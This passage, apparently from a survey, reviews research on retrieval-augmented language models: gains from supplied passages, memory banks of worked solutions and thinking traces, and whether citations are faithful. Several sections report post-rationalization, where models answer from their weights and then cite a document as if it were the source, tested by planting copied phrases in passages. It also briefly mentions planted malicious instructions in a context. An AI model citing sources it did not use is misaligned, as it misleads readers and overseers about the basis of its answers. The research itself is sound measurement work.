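Gemma 4, an open model, overtook GPT-5.4 mini once both had the page, so a low closed-book score doesn't mean a model reads badly. The tiny Ministral model gained least, because it often failed to put the list together even when it had the page. All these gains came from supplying the right page by hand, and a real search would produce smaller ones.

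Among models that can read a passage well, those with lower accuracy without it usually gain more from it. In *NanoKnow* (2026), which tested a family of small models, supplying a passage multiplied accuracy on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, by 4.4 for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found the same pattern with real retrieval, on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which compresses small amounts of fuel to produce fusion. Gemma 4 scored 34.7 without retrieval, 48.5 with one retrieval system and 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without retrieval, and 63.9 and 64.5 with the same two systems. GPT-5.4 still had plenty of room to improve, but without a run on hand-picked passages it isn't clear whether the search or the model limited its gain.

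## Does retrieved memory improve reasoning?

Suppose someone asks a model how much a two-metre steel bar lengthens when it warms by 30 degrees. The model may fail because it doesn't know that steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree. It may know that figure but not know to multiply it by the length and the temperature change. Or it may know both and make an arithmetic mistake, in which case running it five times and taking the most common answer would probably give the correct 0.72 millimetres.

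A memory bank can supply a figure the model lacks, but researchers disagree about whether it can improve reasoning. Some think retrieval only helps a model recall things, and that the ability to reason has to come from training. Others think earlier studies got poor results because they stored the wrong material. An encyclopedia seldom explains how to solve a problem, so a bank of worked solutions might help where Wikipedia doesn't. The tests are hard to interpret because systems with memory often also run the model longer or more often, which can raise scores without any memory, for example by reducing arithmetic errors.

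### Better prediction without better reasoning

Some of the clearest evidence for the view that retrieved memory improves recall but not reasoning comes from tests of kNN-LM, which mixes the words that followed similar stored contexts into the model's prediction. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added kNN-LM to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built one datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks.

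A datastore that matched the test text always lowered perplexity. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 10.63 to 9.74 on Wikipedia text and from 7.90 to 7.23 on mathematics textbooks. The gains did not carry over to reasoning. Across three models, two datastores and six sets of questions that need knowledge and some inference, kNN-LM scored below the plain model in 35 of 36 comparisons, usually by less than a point. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 14.83 to 12.05 with the Wikipedia datastore and to 13.48 with the textbooks.

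In one failure, the question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asks for the number of instruments. The plain model correctly answered 11, but with the datastore it answered 10, because the nearest stored contexts ended in phrases such as "with a total completion time of", which also call for a number.

Geng and colleagues tested two explanations for the poor scores. The first was that the mix might give the datastore too much weight. When they let an optimizer choose the weight λ on labelled examples from two question sets, λ fell from 0.5 to nearly 0, which almost switches the datastore off. The second was that the search might miss the right entries, so they built datastores from the test questions and their answers, which put the correct answer among the neighbours every time. Llama-3-8B's score then rose from 23.64 to 46.40 on Natural Questions, from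 25.14 to 49.85 on HotpotQA, and from 55.80 to 95.60 on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Better search would therefore help a great deal, but even with perfect search the system scored below 50 on two of the three sets. This is probably largely because the neighbours only affect the next-word probabilities, and the model never receives the stored text as input. These results are good evidence against mixing at the output as a way to improve reasoning, but weak evidence about systems that put passages in the input.

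### Combining facts from several entries

One HotpotQA question asks which star of the series *Stargate SG-1* also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The plain model correctly answered Don S. Davis. With kNN-LM's datastore, it answered Michael Shanks, because the stored contexts about *Stargate SG-1* continued with the names of other cast members. kNN-LM has no step for checking whether those actors appeared in *Twin Peaks*.

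When both facts are in the input as text, attention can connect them. In the CORTEX test described earlier, leading models answered most linked questions correctly once they had both documents, so most of the gain from retrieval on such questions comes from supplying the facts.

### Exam questions and a web-scale bank

Lyu and colleagues built their CompactDS bank to challenge the view that retrieval helps only with recall. They tested it on MMLU Pro (ten-option exam questions in 14 subjects), MATH (competition problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with web access). The table shows percent accuracy for two Llama models without retrieval and with ten retrieved passages.

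| Benchmark | 8B, no retrieval | 8B, CompactDS | 70B, no retrieval | 70B, CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

On MMLU Pro, the models chose an option without writing out any steps, so much of the 13-point gain could come from retrieval supplying facts the models lacked. MATH is a better test of reasoning, because the models worked through each problem in writing. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 63 more of the 700 problems with retrieval than without. The larger model gained less on both benchmarks and lost accuracy in all three GPQA subjects.

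The effect of retrieval depends heavily on what the bank contains. In a simpler setup with three passages, a bank of only mathematics pages raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 46.9 to 52.7, while the 2018 Wikipedia passages common in retrieval research lowered it to 46.1. This supports the idea that earlier studies stored the wrong material. However, mathematics pages contain both theorems and worked examples, and the gain could come from either.

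A bank this broad may also contain the test questions, so Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs that overlapped too much with a question, measured by shared runs of 13 consecutive words. They deleted a CompactDS paragraph if shared runs made up over 70% of the distinct runs in the paragraph and question combined, and a Google Search paragraph if it shared even one run. Google Search raised the MMLU Pro score from 39.8 to 46.4 without this filter, but only to 42.8 with it. More than half of the apparent gain from web search therefore came from paragraphs that repeated part of the question. The looser rule for CompactDS can let more of these paragraphs through.

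Models trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering may also react differently to ordinary passages. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) gave CompactDS passages to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.4% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 66.9% to 60.2% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Lyu and colleagues had found a gain on GPQA Diamond with another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, from 58.1% to 63.1%, or ten questions. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the effect of ordinary passages on reasoning models remains uncertain.

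### Retrieving thinking traces

A memory bank could hold examples of reasoning for a model that needs to know how to proceed. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) stored thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer, including false starts and checks. Google's Gemini-2-thinking had written the traces while solving about 59,000 problems. The researchers cut them into 512-token pieces, used an ordinary embedding search to retrieve the three best matches for each new question, and placed these before the question. They also had a small model rewrite the traces as short lists of steps, summaries, or lists of mistakes to avoid, which cost $64.74 in total.

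The table shows the percent accuracy of three models (GPT-5, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and Gemini-2.5-Flash) on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026.

| Memory bank | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| CompactDS | 88.3 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Final solutions, without the thinking | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
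| Thinking traces, whole | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Thinking traces, in pieces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Traces rewritten as mistakes to avoid | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Traces rewritten as summaries | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

With trace pieces, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 16 more problems than with no bank, and GPT-5 solved three more. A rough way to judge such gains is the standard error of the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n problems:

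$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

GPT-5's 5-point gain is smaller than its standard error of 5.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. GPT-5 also got the same score with the GitHub bank as with the traces. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 26.7 points with a standard error of 8.3, which is too large a gain to be chance. The standard error formula treats the two runs as if they used different problems, and comparing them problem by problem would be more precise.

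Arabzadeh and colleagues describe the scores as averages over eight attempts per problem, which would reduce noise. But every AIME score they report corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 60, which would rarely happen with such averages, so it is unclear how they combined the attempts. They also picked each model's best result from several versions of the bank after seeing the test scores, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new problems.

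### What the traces contribute

Part of the large gain for Gemini-2.5-Flash may come from shorter reasoning, since each answer was limited to 16,000 tokens. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest set of whole numbers with a certain number of related sets. Without retrieval, all eight attempts stopped mid-sentence. With retrieved lists of mistakes, seven of the eight reached the right answer, 107. The lists warned against errors in other problems about sets, such as assuming a structure that the problem doesn't state. These warnings may have improved the model's approach or helped it finish within the limit. A test with a higher token limit would help separate these explanations.

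The traces also contain related problems, which might help the model even without the thinking. The bank of final solutions tests this because it covers the same problems but leaves out the thinking. It raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 15 points, more than half the gain from the trace pieces, but lowered GPT-5's score by five points.

The result also depends on which model wrote the traces. Traces that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for the same 59,000 problems lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's AIME score from 53.3 to 45.0 and GPT-5's GPQA Diamond score from 83.8 to 52.0. Ordinary banks sometimes did similar harm. Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, cut GPT-OSS-120B's GPQA Diamond score from 70.7 to 34.3, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The other two models lost less than a point with the same bank, so the drop probably has as much to do with how GPT-OSS-120B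 handled the passages as with their content.

Arabzadeh and colleagues guarded against contamination more carefully than most studies do. The AIME problems appeared after the collections used to build the bank, and the team removed any stored item whose 13-token overlap with a test question exceeded 5%. This removed about 1.8% of the data. The overlap check catches copies but misses reworded problems and different problems that can be solved with the same trick. Release dates don't protect against contamination for older benchmarks such as MATH, from 2021. On MATH, the traces rewritten as steps raised the scores of four smaller models by 6.8 to 13.6 points.

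About 90% of the stored traces concern mathematics, and the gains outside mathematics were much smaller. With pieces of these traces, the three models gained 1 to 2 points on GPQA Diamond and 1 to 3.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Arabzadeh and colleagues call this a weak test of whether the method carries over to other fields, because problems in science and programming, like those in mathematics, involve methods such as checking and backtracking. They make no claim about fields that have little in common with the stored problems.

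### A fact or a method?

Wu, Sachan and colleagues compared facts and methods without a search that could fail. For each problem in AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 wrote two short paragraphs. One gave background facts such as definitions and formulas, and the other described how to approach that type of problem, without any numbers or intermediate results. The researchers gave models one of the two paragraphs along with the problem to solve. The table shows the average gain in percentage points across the three benchmarks.

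| Model | With facts | With a method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B) | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Methods helped more than facts for every model, but mostly by only one or two points. This may be partly because GPT-5.2 was instructed to write the method as a hint for solving the problem, but not to explain how the facts connect to the question. The strongest model, QwQ-32B, gained very little from either paragraph, and on AIME both lowered its score slightly. It may have already learned most of the methods it needs.

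The test also gives each model a paragraph that a stronger model wrote for that exact problem, whereas a real memory bank must already contain a suitable method, and the search must find it.

### A bank of 32 million methods

Wu, Sachan and colleagues then built such a bank, Reasoning Memory. It works in four steps:

1. **Store.** Ahead of time, a model splits about three million solved problems into smaller questions and writes a short general method for each, which gives 32 million entries. One entry answers the question of how to convert a number from any base to base 10, with steps such as multiplying each digit by the matching power of the base.
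2. **Search.** When the solving model starts to think, the system inserts a sentence into its reasoning that announces a search for a similar, simpler problem. The model's next sentence becomes the query, which the system compares with the stored questions.
3. **Insert.** Each retrieved method goes into a separate group of attempts, in the middle of the model's reasoning.
4. **Select.** The system drops methods that lead to long attempts and keeps the shortest of the remaining attempts, because uncertain reasoning tends to run longer.

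The selection step can raise accuracy without any memory, so the researchers also ran it alone, with the same number of attempts. They tested three reasoning models on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Averaged over all 18 combinations, accuracy was 50.0% for the plain models, 54.9% with 30 attempts and selection, and 59.8% when the 30 attempts also used retrieved methods. So about half of the improvement came from making more attempts and selecting among them, and the other half came from the memory.

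Programming methods alone helped more than mathematics methods alone, even on AIME. Wu, Sachan and colleagues suggest that programming solutions contain general habits, such as splitting a problem into cases and checking the result. The mixed bank still worked best for mathematics and programming. But it covers the same fields as the tests, and Wu and colleagues warn that removing test questions from the source data doesn't eliminate the risk of overlap.

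When Wu, Sachan and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the opening 256 tokens of the three best-matching traces, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 78.9% to 68.3%, whereas Arabzadeh and colleagues found a gain from retrieved traces. The results may differ because Wu, Sachan and colleagues used only the openings, while Arabzadeh and colleagues searched pieces from anywhere in a trace. On AIME 2025, passages from ordinary web pages found through Google raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 58.6% to 76.7%, the same score it reached with eight attempts and retrieved methods.

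### When the search returns the wrong method

Retrieving a wrong method can be worse than retrieving none. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) tested retrieval on graph problems. A graph is a set of points with links between them, such as towns and roads, and a typical problem is to find the shortest route between two points. When the models reasoned in words, the memory bank held common algorithms with worked examples. When they wrote a program to compute the answer, it held descriptions of the functions in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs.

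Retrieval improved answers written in words, by about 21% for Qwen2.5 models, but made programs worse on average when the graph was part of the input. It helped programs mainly when the question named a classic graph problem, because the search could then find the right algorithm. When the question was phrased as an everyday story, the retrieved algorithm could lead the model to the wrong approach.

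A question might ask which road closure would cut a village off from the rest of the county. A search could return a shortest-path algorithm, because examples of it often mention roads and villages, but the right method is to look for a link whose removal splits the graph in two. ArcMemo's embedding search had a similar problem, since most of the concepts it retrieved were irrelevant to the puzzle. For stories that don't match any standard algorithm, retrieval made the answers in words worse as well.

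The benchmark also contains problems that combine up to four tasks. Without retrieval, accuracy was 14.5 to 21.2 points lower on combinations of four tasks than on single tasks, depending on whether the models wrote programs. The detailed comparison with retrieval covers only single tasks, so it doesn't test whether a memory bank helps models combine tasks.

### Shorter and longer thinking

Memory can also change how much a model needs to write. A reasoning model's accuracy improves with more thinking at first, but can fall if the model continues for too long. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) reports this pattern for four models on three mathematics benchmarks. When the system added solved examples from a bank to the reasoning, accuracy rose or held steady as the token budget grew. The examples counted towards the same budget, so the models wrote less text of their own, and extra computation can't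 explain the gain. The examples may supply a method, or they may just interrupt reasoning that is no longer useful.

In *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used memory to make up for shorter reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer with full reasoning, with brief notes only, and with brief notes plus retrieved memories from solved examples. The table shows percent accuracy, followed in brackets by the average number of tokens the model wrote.

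| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Brief notes | Brief notes with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 91.4 (299) | 67.9 (51) | 89.3 (187) |
| MATH | 72.8 (569) | 43.0 (100) | 71.0 (460) |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 60.8 (321) | 41.0 (46) | 70.5 (143) |
| MMLU science questions | 62.1 (453) | 60.4 (48) | 67.0 (277) |

Memory restored most or all of the accuracy that the brief notes had lost. In one word problem about cards, the model's brief notes included the total but not the final subtraction. A retrieved memory with the pattern "total, part, left" led the model to do the subtraction. But with memory, the model also wrote three to six times as much as with brief notes alone, so some of the improvement probably comes from the longer reasoning. Accuracy with memory was slightly lower than with full reasoning on GSM8K and MATH, and higher on the other two benchmarks.

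The method saves time because a model reads much faster than it writes. Adding M tokens of memory to the input and saving D tokens of output is faster when

$$M\,\tau_{\text{pre}} < D\,\tau_{\text{dec}}$$

where τ_pre is the time to read one token and τ_dec the time to write one. Zhang and colleagues measured that writing one token takes as long as reading about 15 to 87 tokens, depending on the dataset and on how many questions the system handles at once. On GSM8K, memory added about 1,066 input tokens and saved 112 output tokens compared with full reasoning, or roughly 10 tokens read for each token saved.

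On MATH, an answer took 5.12 seconds with full reasoning and 4.49 seconds with memory, not counting the search. The most accurate search method adds about 0.68 seconds per question, which would bring the total to 5.17 seconds, slightly longer than full reasoning. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless state that their method stays faster on every dataset. A keyword search takes about a millisecond and was nearly as accurate.

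The form of the memories made a large difference. On AIME 2024, short summaries of past solutions raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, from 55.0% to 61.7%, while full past reasoning lowered it to 43.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain from summaries amounts to two problems. The drop from full reasoning is larger and agrees with what Wu, Sachan and colleagues found for unedited traces.

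Zhang and colleagues also tested memories picked at random from the bank. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy with brief notes was 43.0% without memory, 50.2% with random memories and 56.2% with the best search method. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on finding a relevant entry. The random examples may have shown the model a more careful way to lay out its work, or prompted it to write more.

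## Can an answer be traced to the entries that produced it?

A cited passage can support a sentence that the model wrote mostly from its weights, as in the quiz clue about Hemingway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes citation correctness, which requires only that the passage support the sentence, from citation faithfulness, which also requires that the passage influenced it.

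Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?". The system retrieves document 1, which states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2, which praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation, which can come about in different ways:

- The model takes the answer from document 1 and cites document 1. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model already knows the answer from training, finds that document 1 agrees, and cites it. The citation is correct but not faithful.
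- The model already knows the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears in it. The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from its weights and then finds a document to cite. The resulting citation looks exactly like a faithful one.

Under one formal definition, a citation of document a for statement s is faithful if a is among the retrieved documents, a supports s, and a had a causal effect on s. Faithfulness is therefore stricter than correctness, which does not require the causal effect.

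For someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, a correct citation is enough. Faithfulness matters more when readers can't easily judge the support, as with long legal or medical documents. It also matters to whoever maintains the bank. If a model has been giving a maximum dose from its weights while citing a hospital's manual, it may keep giving the old dose after the hospital changes the manual, and cite a page that now contradicts it.

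Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Their citations can be correct but not faithful, because the documents could not have influenced the answer.

### How often do sources support the answer?

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested sourcing in deployed assistants. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers with significant problems.

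| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

The 31% includes wrong citations, answers with no source, and answers whose claims about sources nobody could check. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to Radio France" and linked to a different outlet or to nothing. Every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have followed this request only in its wording. People who don't ask for a particular source might see fewer of these errors.

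ChatGPT's answer to a question about China's exports included many figures that were in neither of its two sources. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico had been renamed, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three of them in its answer. The other six included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. An auditor therefore can't treat a list of sources as a list of what the model used.

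In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, though the assistants have changed a great deal since those figures were collected.

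Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes a more recent analysis of the AI summaries Google shows with its search results, in which the cited sources did not support one in nine claims. This rate is much lower than the EBU and BBC one, but it is per claim rather than per answer. If each claim independently had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with five claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

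### Checking support automatically

Few organisations can have journalists read thousands of answers, so many use automatic scorers that compare a statement with its cited evidence. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight such scorers against human judgments in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* They measured each scorer's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen supported statement above a randomly chosen unsupported one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for guessing.

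The table shows four of the eight scorers. Word overlap counts shared words, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens. The natural language inference (NLI) model judges whether one text implies another, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | NLI model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
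| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

The NLI model was the best of all eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short answers, but little better than guessing on LFQA, which has long ones. Answer length alone can't explain the failure, because HAGRID's answers are also long and the NLI model did best there. Letting the model read twice as much text didn't help. Ding and colleagues couldn't identify a dataset property that predicts which scorer will work.

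Ding and colleagues also chose a scorer by its average result on three of the first four datasets and used it on the remaining one. On average, this scorer fell short of the best one by 0.172. Always using MiniCheck reduced the average shortfall to 0.044, but MiniCheck was still weak on ExpertQA, where no scorer exceeded 0.62. They therefore recommend testing scorers on a sample of human judgments from the same type of data.

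A leading language model can also act as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15% of the items ended up without a usable score. Adding a second model doesn't solve the problem. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 items, their agreement was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hallucination rates that Fan and colleagues measured with an automated judge may contain similar errors.

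These scorers can test only citation correctness. In the Berlin example, they would score the citation of document 1 the same whether the model had read the answer there or already knew it.

### The Command R+ experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness with Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used questions from Natural Questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had three steps:

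1. The model answers a question and cites passages for its statements.
2. The researchers copy a cited statement, usually a phrase of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its input, and the researchers check whether it now cites that document for the statement.

The appended phrase has no context and supports nothing, so a model that cites the source of its answer should ignore it.

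| Document that received the phrase | Questions tested | Cited the altered document (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12 |
| Relevant document that the model hadn't cited | 702 | 57 |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55 |

The researchers calculated these percentages after excluding the 30% to 37% of tests in which the new answer didn't repeat the old statement. The 12% for random documents is 116 out of 936 tests, which would be under 9% of all 1,344.

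In the condition where it happened most, Command R+ cited a document 57% of the time after the researchers had tampered with it. The paper's abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't measure what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalized.

The results also don't show that the model answered from its weights. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it may have kept the original source and added the altered one. It may also have read the answer in the right passage and then cited the wrong one. This is plausible because Cohere's recommended prompt has the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the extra document doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking at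 the model's internal states.

The experiment shows that a few copied words can often attract a citation. The difference between 12% and 57% suggests that this works much better when the document is already on topic, though an on-topic document that contains the phrase may also look like real support.

### Repeating the test with a control

The Command R+ experiment had no control, a matching run without the copied phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and subtracted its rate:

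$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could be cited only by displacing another. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger passage was still in its input.

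The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the four words | Cited with the words (%) | Cited without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0 | 0 |
| Taken from a different question | 10.8 | 0 |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 84.1 | 100 |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting only the matching sentence | 13.0 | 0 |

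The control matters because the model had already cited all of the passages counted in the 84.1% before anyone planted anything, so that figure is not evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the copied statement, so earlier citations don't explain their 55%.

Across the three datasets based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to a previously uncited passage where the words had been planted in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%). On RAGTruth, which uses web pages, the rate was 2.9%. These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies differ in the model, the citation format and the length of the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those where the new answer didn't repeat the old words.

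They then tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The rewards ignored citations, so there was no reason to expect more faithful ones, and the agents didn't produce them. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original model, and the third, R-Search, was worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9%. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches.

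Khan and Bhuyan note that citing the episode summary could count as following instructions too literally, since the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the summary contained part of the answer after the planting. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. Neither study included the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how far newer models share the problem.

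### Removing entries one at a time

Removing entries from the input is a more direct way to find what influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, there may be no passage that supports the statement, but removing the misread passage should make the model less likely to write it.

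The simplest method, leave-one-out, doesn't need a new answer each time. It takes the original answer R and measures how much less likely the model is to produce it without source s_i, where C is the full set of sources and Q the question:

$$\text{score}_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q)$$

If removing a passage lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the passage's score is 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the score is 0.

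Leave-one-out reruns the model once for each source, with that source removed, which takes little compute for 10 passages but a lot for hundreds of sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests faster approximations, including one that uses a smaller model in place of the original, but the smaller that model is, the less its scores match the original's. Designs like Klett and Ahle's retrieve separately for every token, so they require an impractical number of removals.

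### When two entries contain the same fact

Leave-one-out can miss entries that mattered. Suppose a user asks when a small museum closes on Fridays, and the system retrieves a staff handbook and an email that both give the time as 6 pm. The model can't know this from training. The probability of the answer "6 pm" might be:

| Entries in the input | Probability of "6 pm" |
|---|---|
| Handbook and email | 0.95 |
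| Handbook only | 0.94 |
| Email only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either the handbook or the email alone lowers the probability by 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.90. An auditor who removed one entry at a time would conclude that neither mattered and that the answer came from the model's weights. Testing every combination would reveal the joint effect, but 10 entries have 1,024 combinations.

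ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tests a random sample of combinations:

1. Make a set of altered inputs, keeping or dropping each source at random with equal probability.
2. For each input, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model.
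3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources present. The weight of each source is its score.

With v_i equal to 1 if source i is present and 0 if not, the fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

In the museum example, ContextCite gives the handbook and the email a weight of 2.9 each if the four combinations of including or omitting them come up equally often. Leave-one-out gives each only 0.19 on the same log-odds scale. ContextCite finds both entries because half of the inputs without the handbook also lack the email.

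But a linear model adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a case where either entry is enough on its own. Here it predicts a probability of 0.99 with both entries, 0.80 with one and 0.17 with neither. It therefore overstates the effect of deleting only the email, which would leave the answer almost unchanged. An auditor can use ContextCite to find the few entries that matter and then test those in every combination.

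ContextCite needs few runs. In one example, 32 random inputs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This works because the fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage of text, so fewer removals than sources can be enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarisation with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out. In another test, they planted malicious instructions in the input, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

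### Knowledge in the weights

In the Berlin example, the model's weights act like a second copy of document 1. The model would almost certainly still answer "Berlin" without the document, so the document's score would be close to zero. That score would show that the model didn't need document 1, but the model may still have used it. An auditor can't remove the fact from the weights to check whether it did.

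Changing the document, as Klett and Ahle did with Wikipedia articles, is more informative than removing it. If an auditor replaces "Berlin" with "Bonn" in document 1 and the model answers "Bonn", the model was relying on the document, at least in the altered run. If the model still answers "Berlin", it may have ignored the document, or it may have processed it without adopting the false claim. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by defining a citation as faithful only if changing the relevant information in the cited document changes either the answer or the way the model reaches it.

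All these tests rerun the model, so they work only if the auditor has the same model and a log of the exact input.

### Attention and internal states

Attention weights could be a quick way to trace an answer to its sources, because the model already computes them as it writes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summed the attention to each source, averaged over all layers and heads. On Llama-3-8B, this was nearly as good as ContextCite at finding the sources whose removal affected the answer. On Phi-3-mini it was much worse, so an auditor can't rely on the method without first testing it against source removals on the same model.

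Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, look at the model's internal states instead. Their method takes the vectors that a layer near the middle of the network computes for the most distinctive words of the answer, and averages them into one vector, v_ans. A separate embedding model turns the retrieved text into another vector, and a linear map converts that to the same size, giving v_doc. The method then measures the distance between them:

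$$D = \sqrt{(v_{\text{ans}} - v_{\text{doc}})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (v_{\text{ans}} - v_{\text{doc}})}$$

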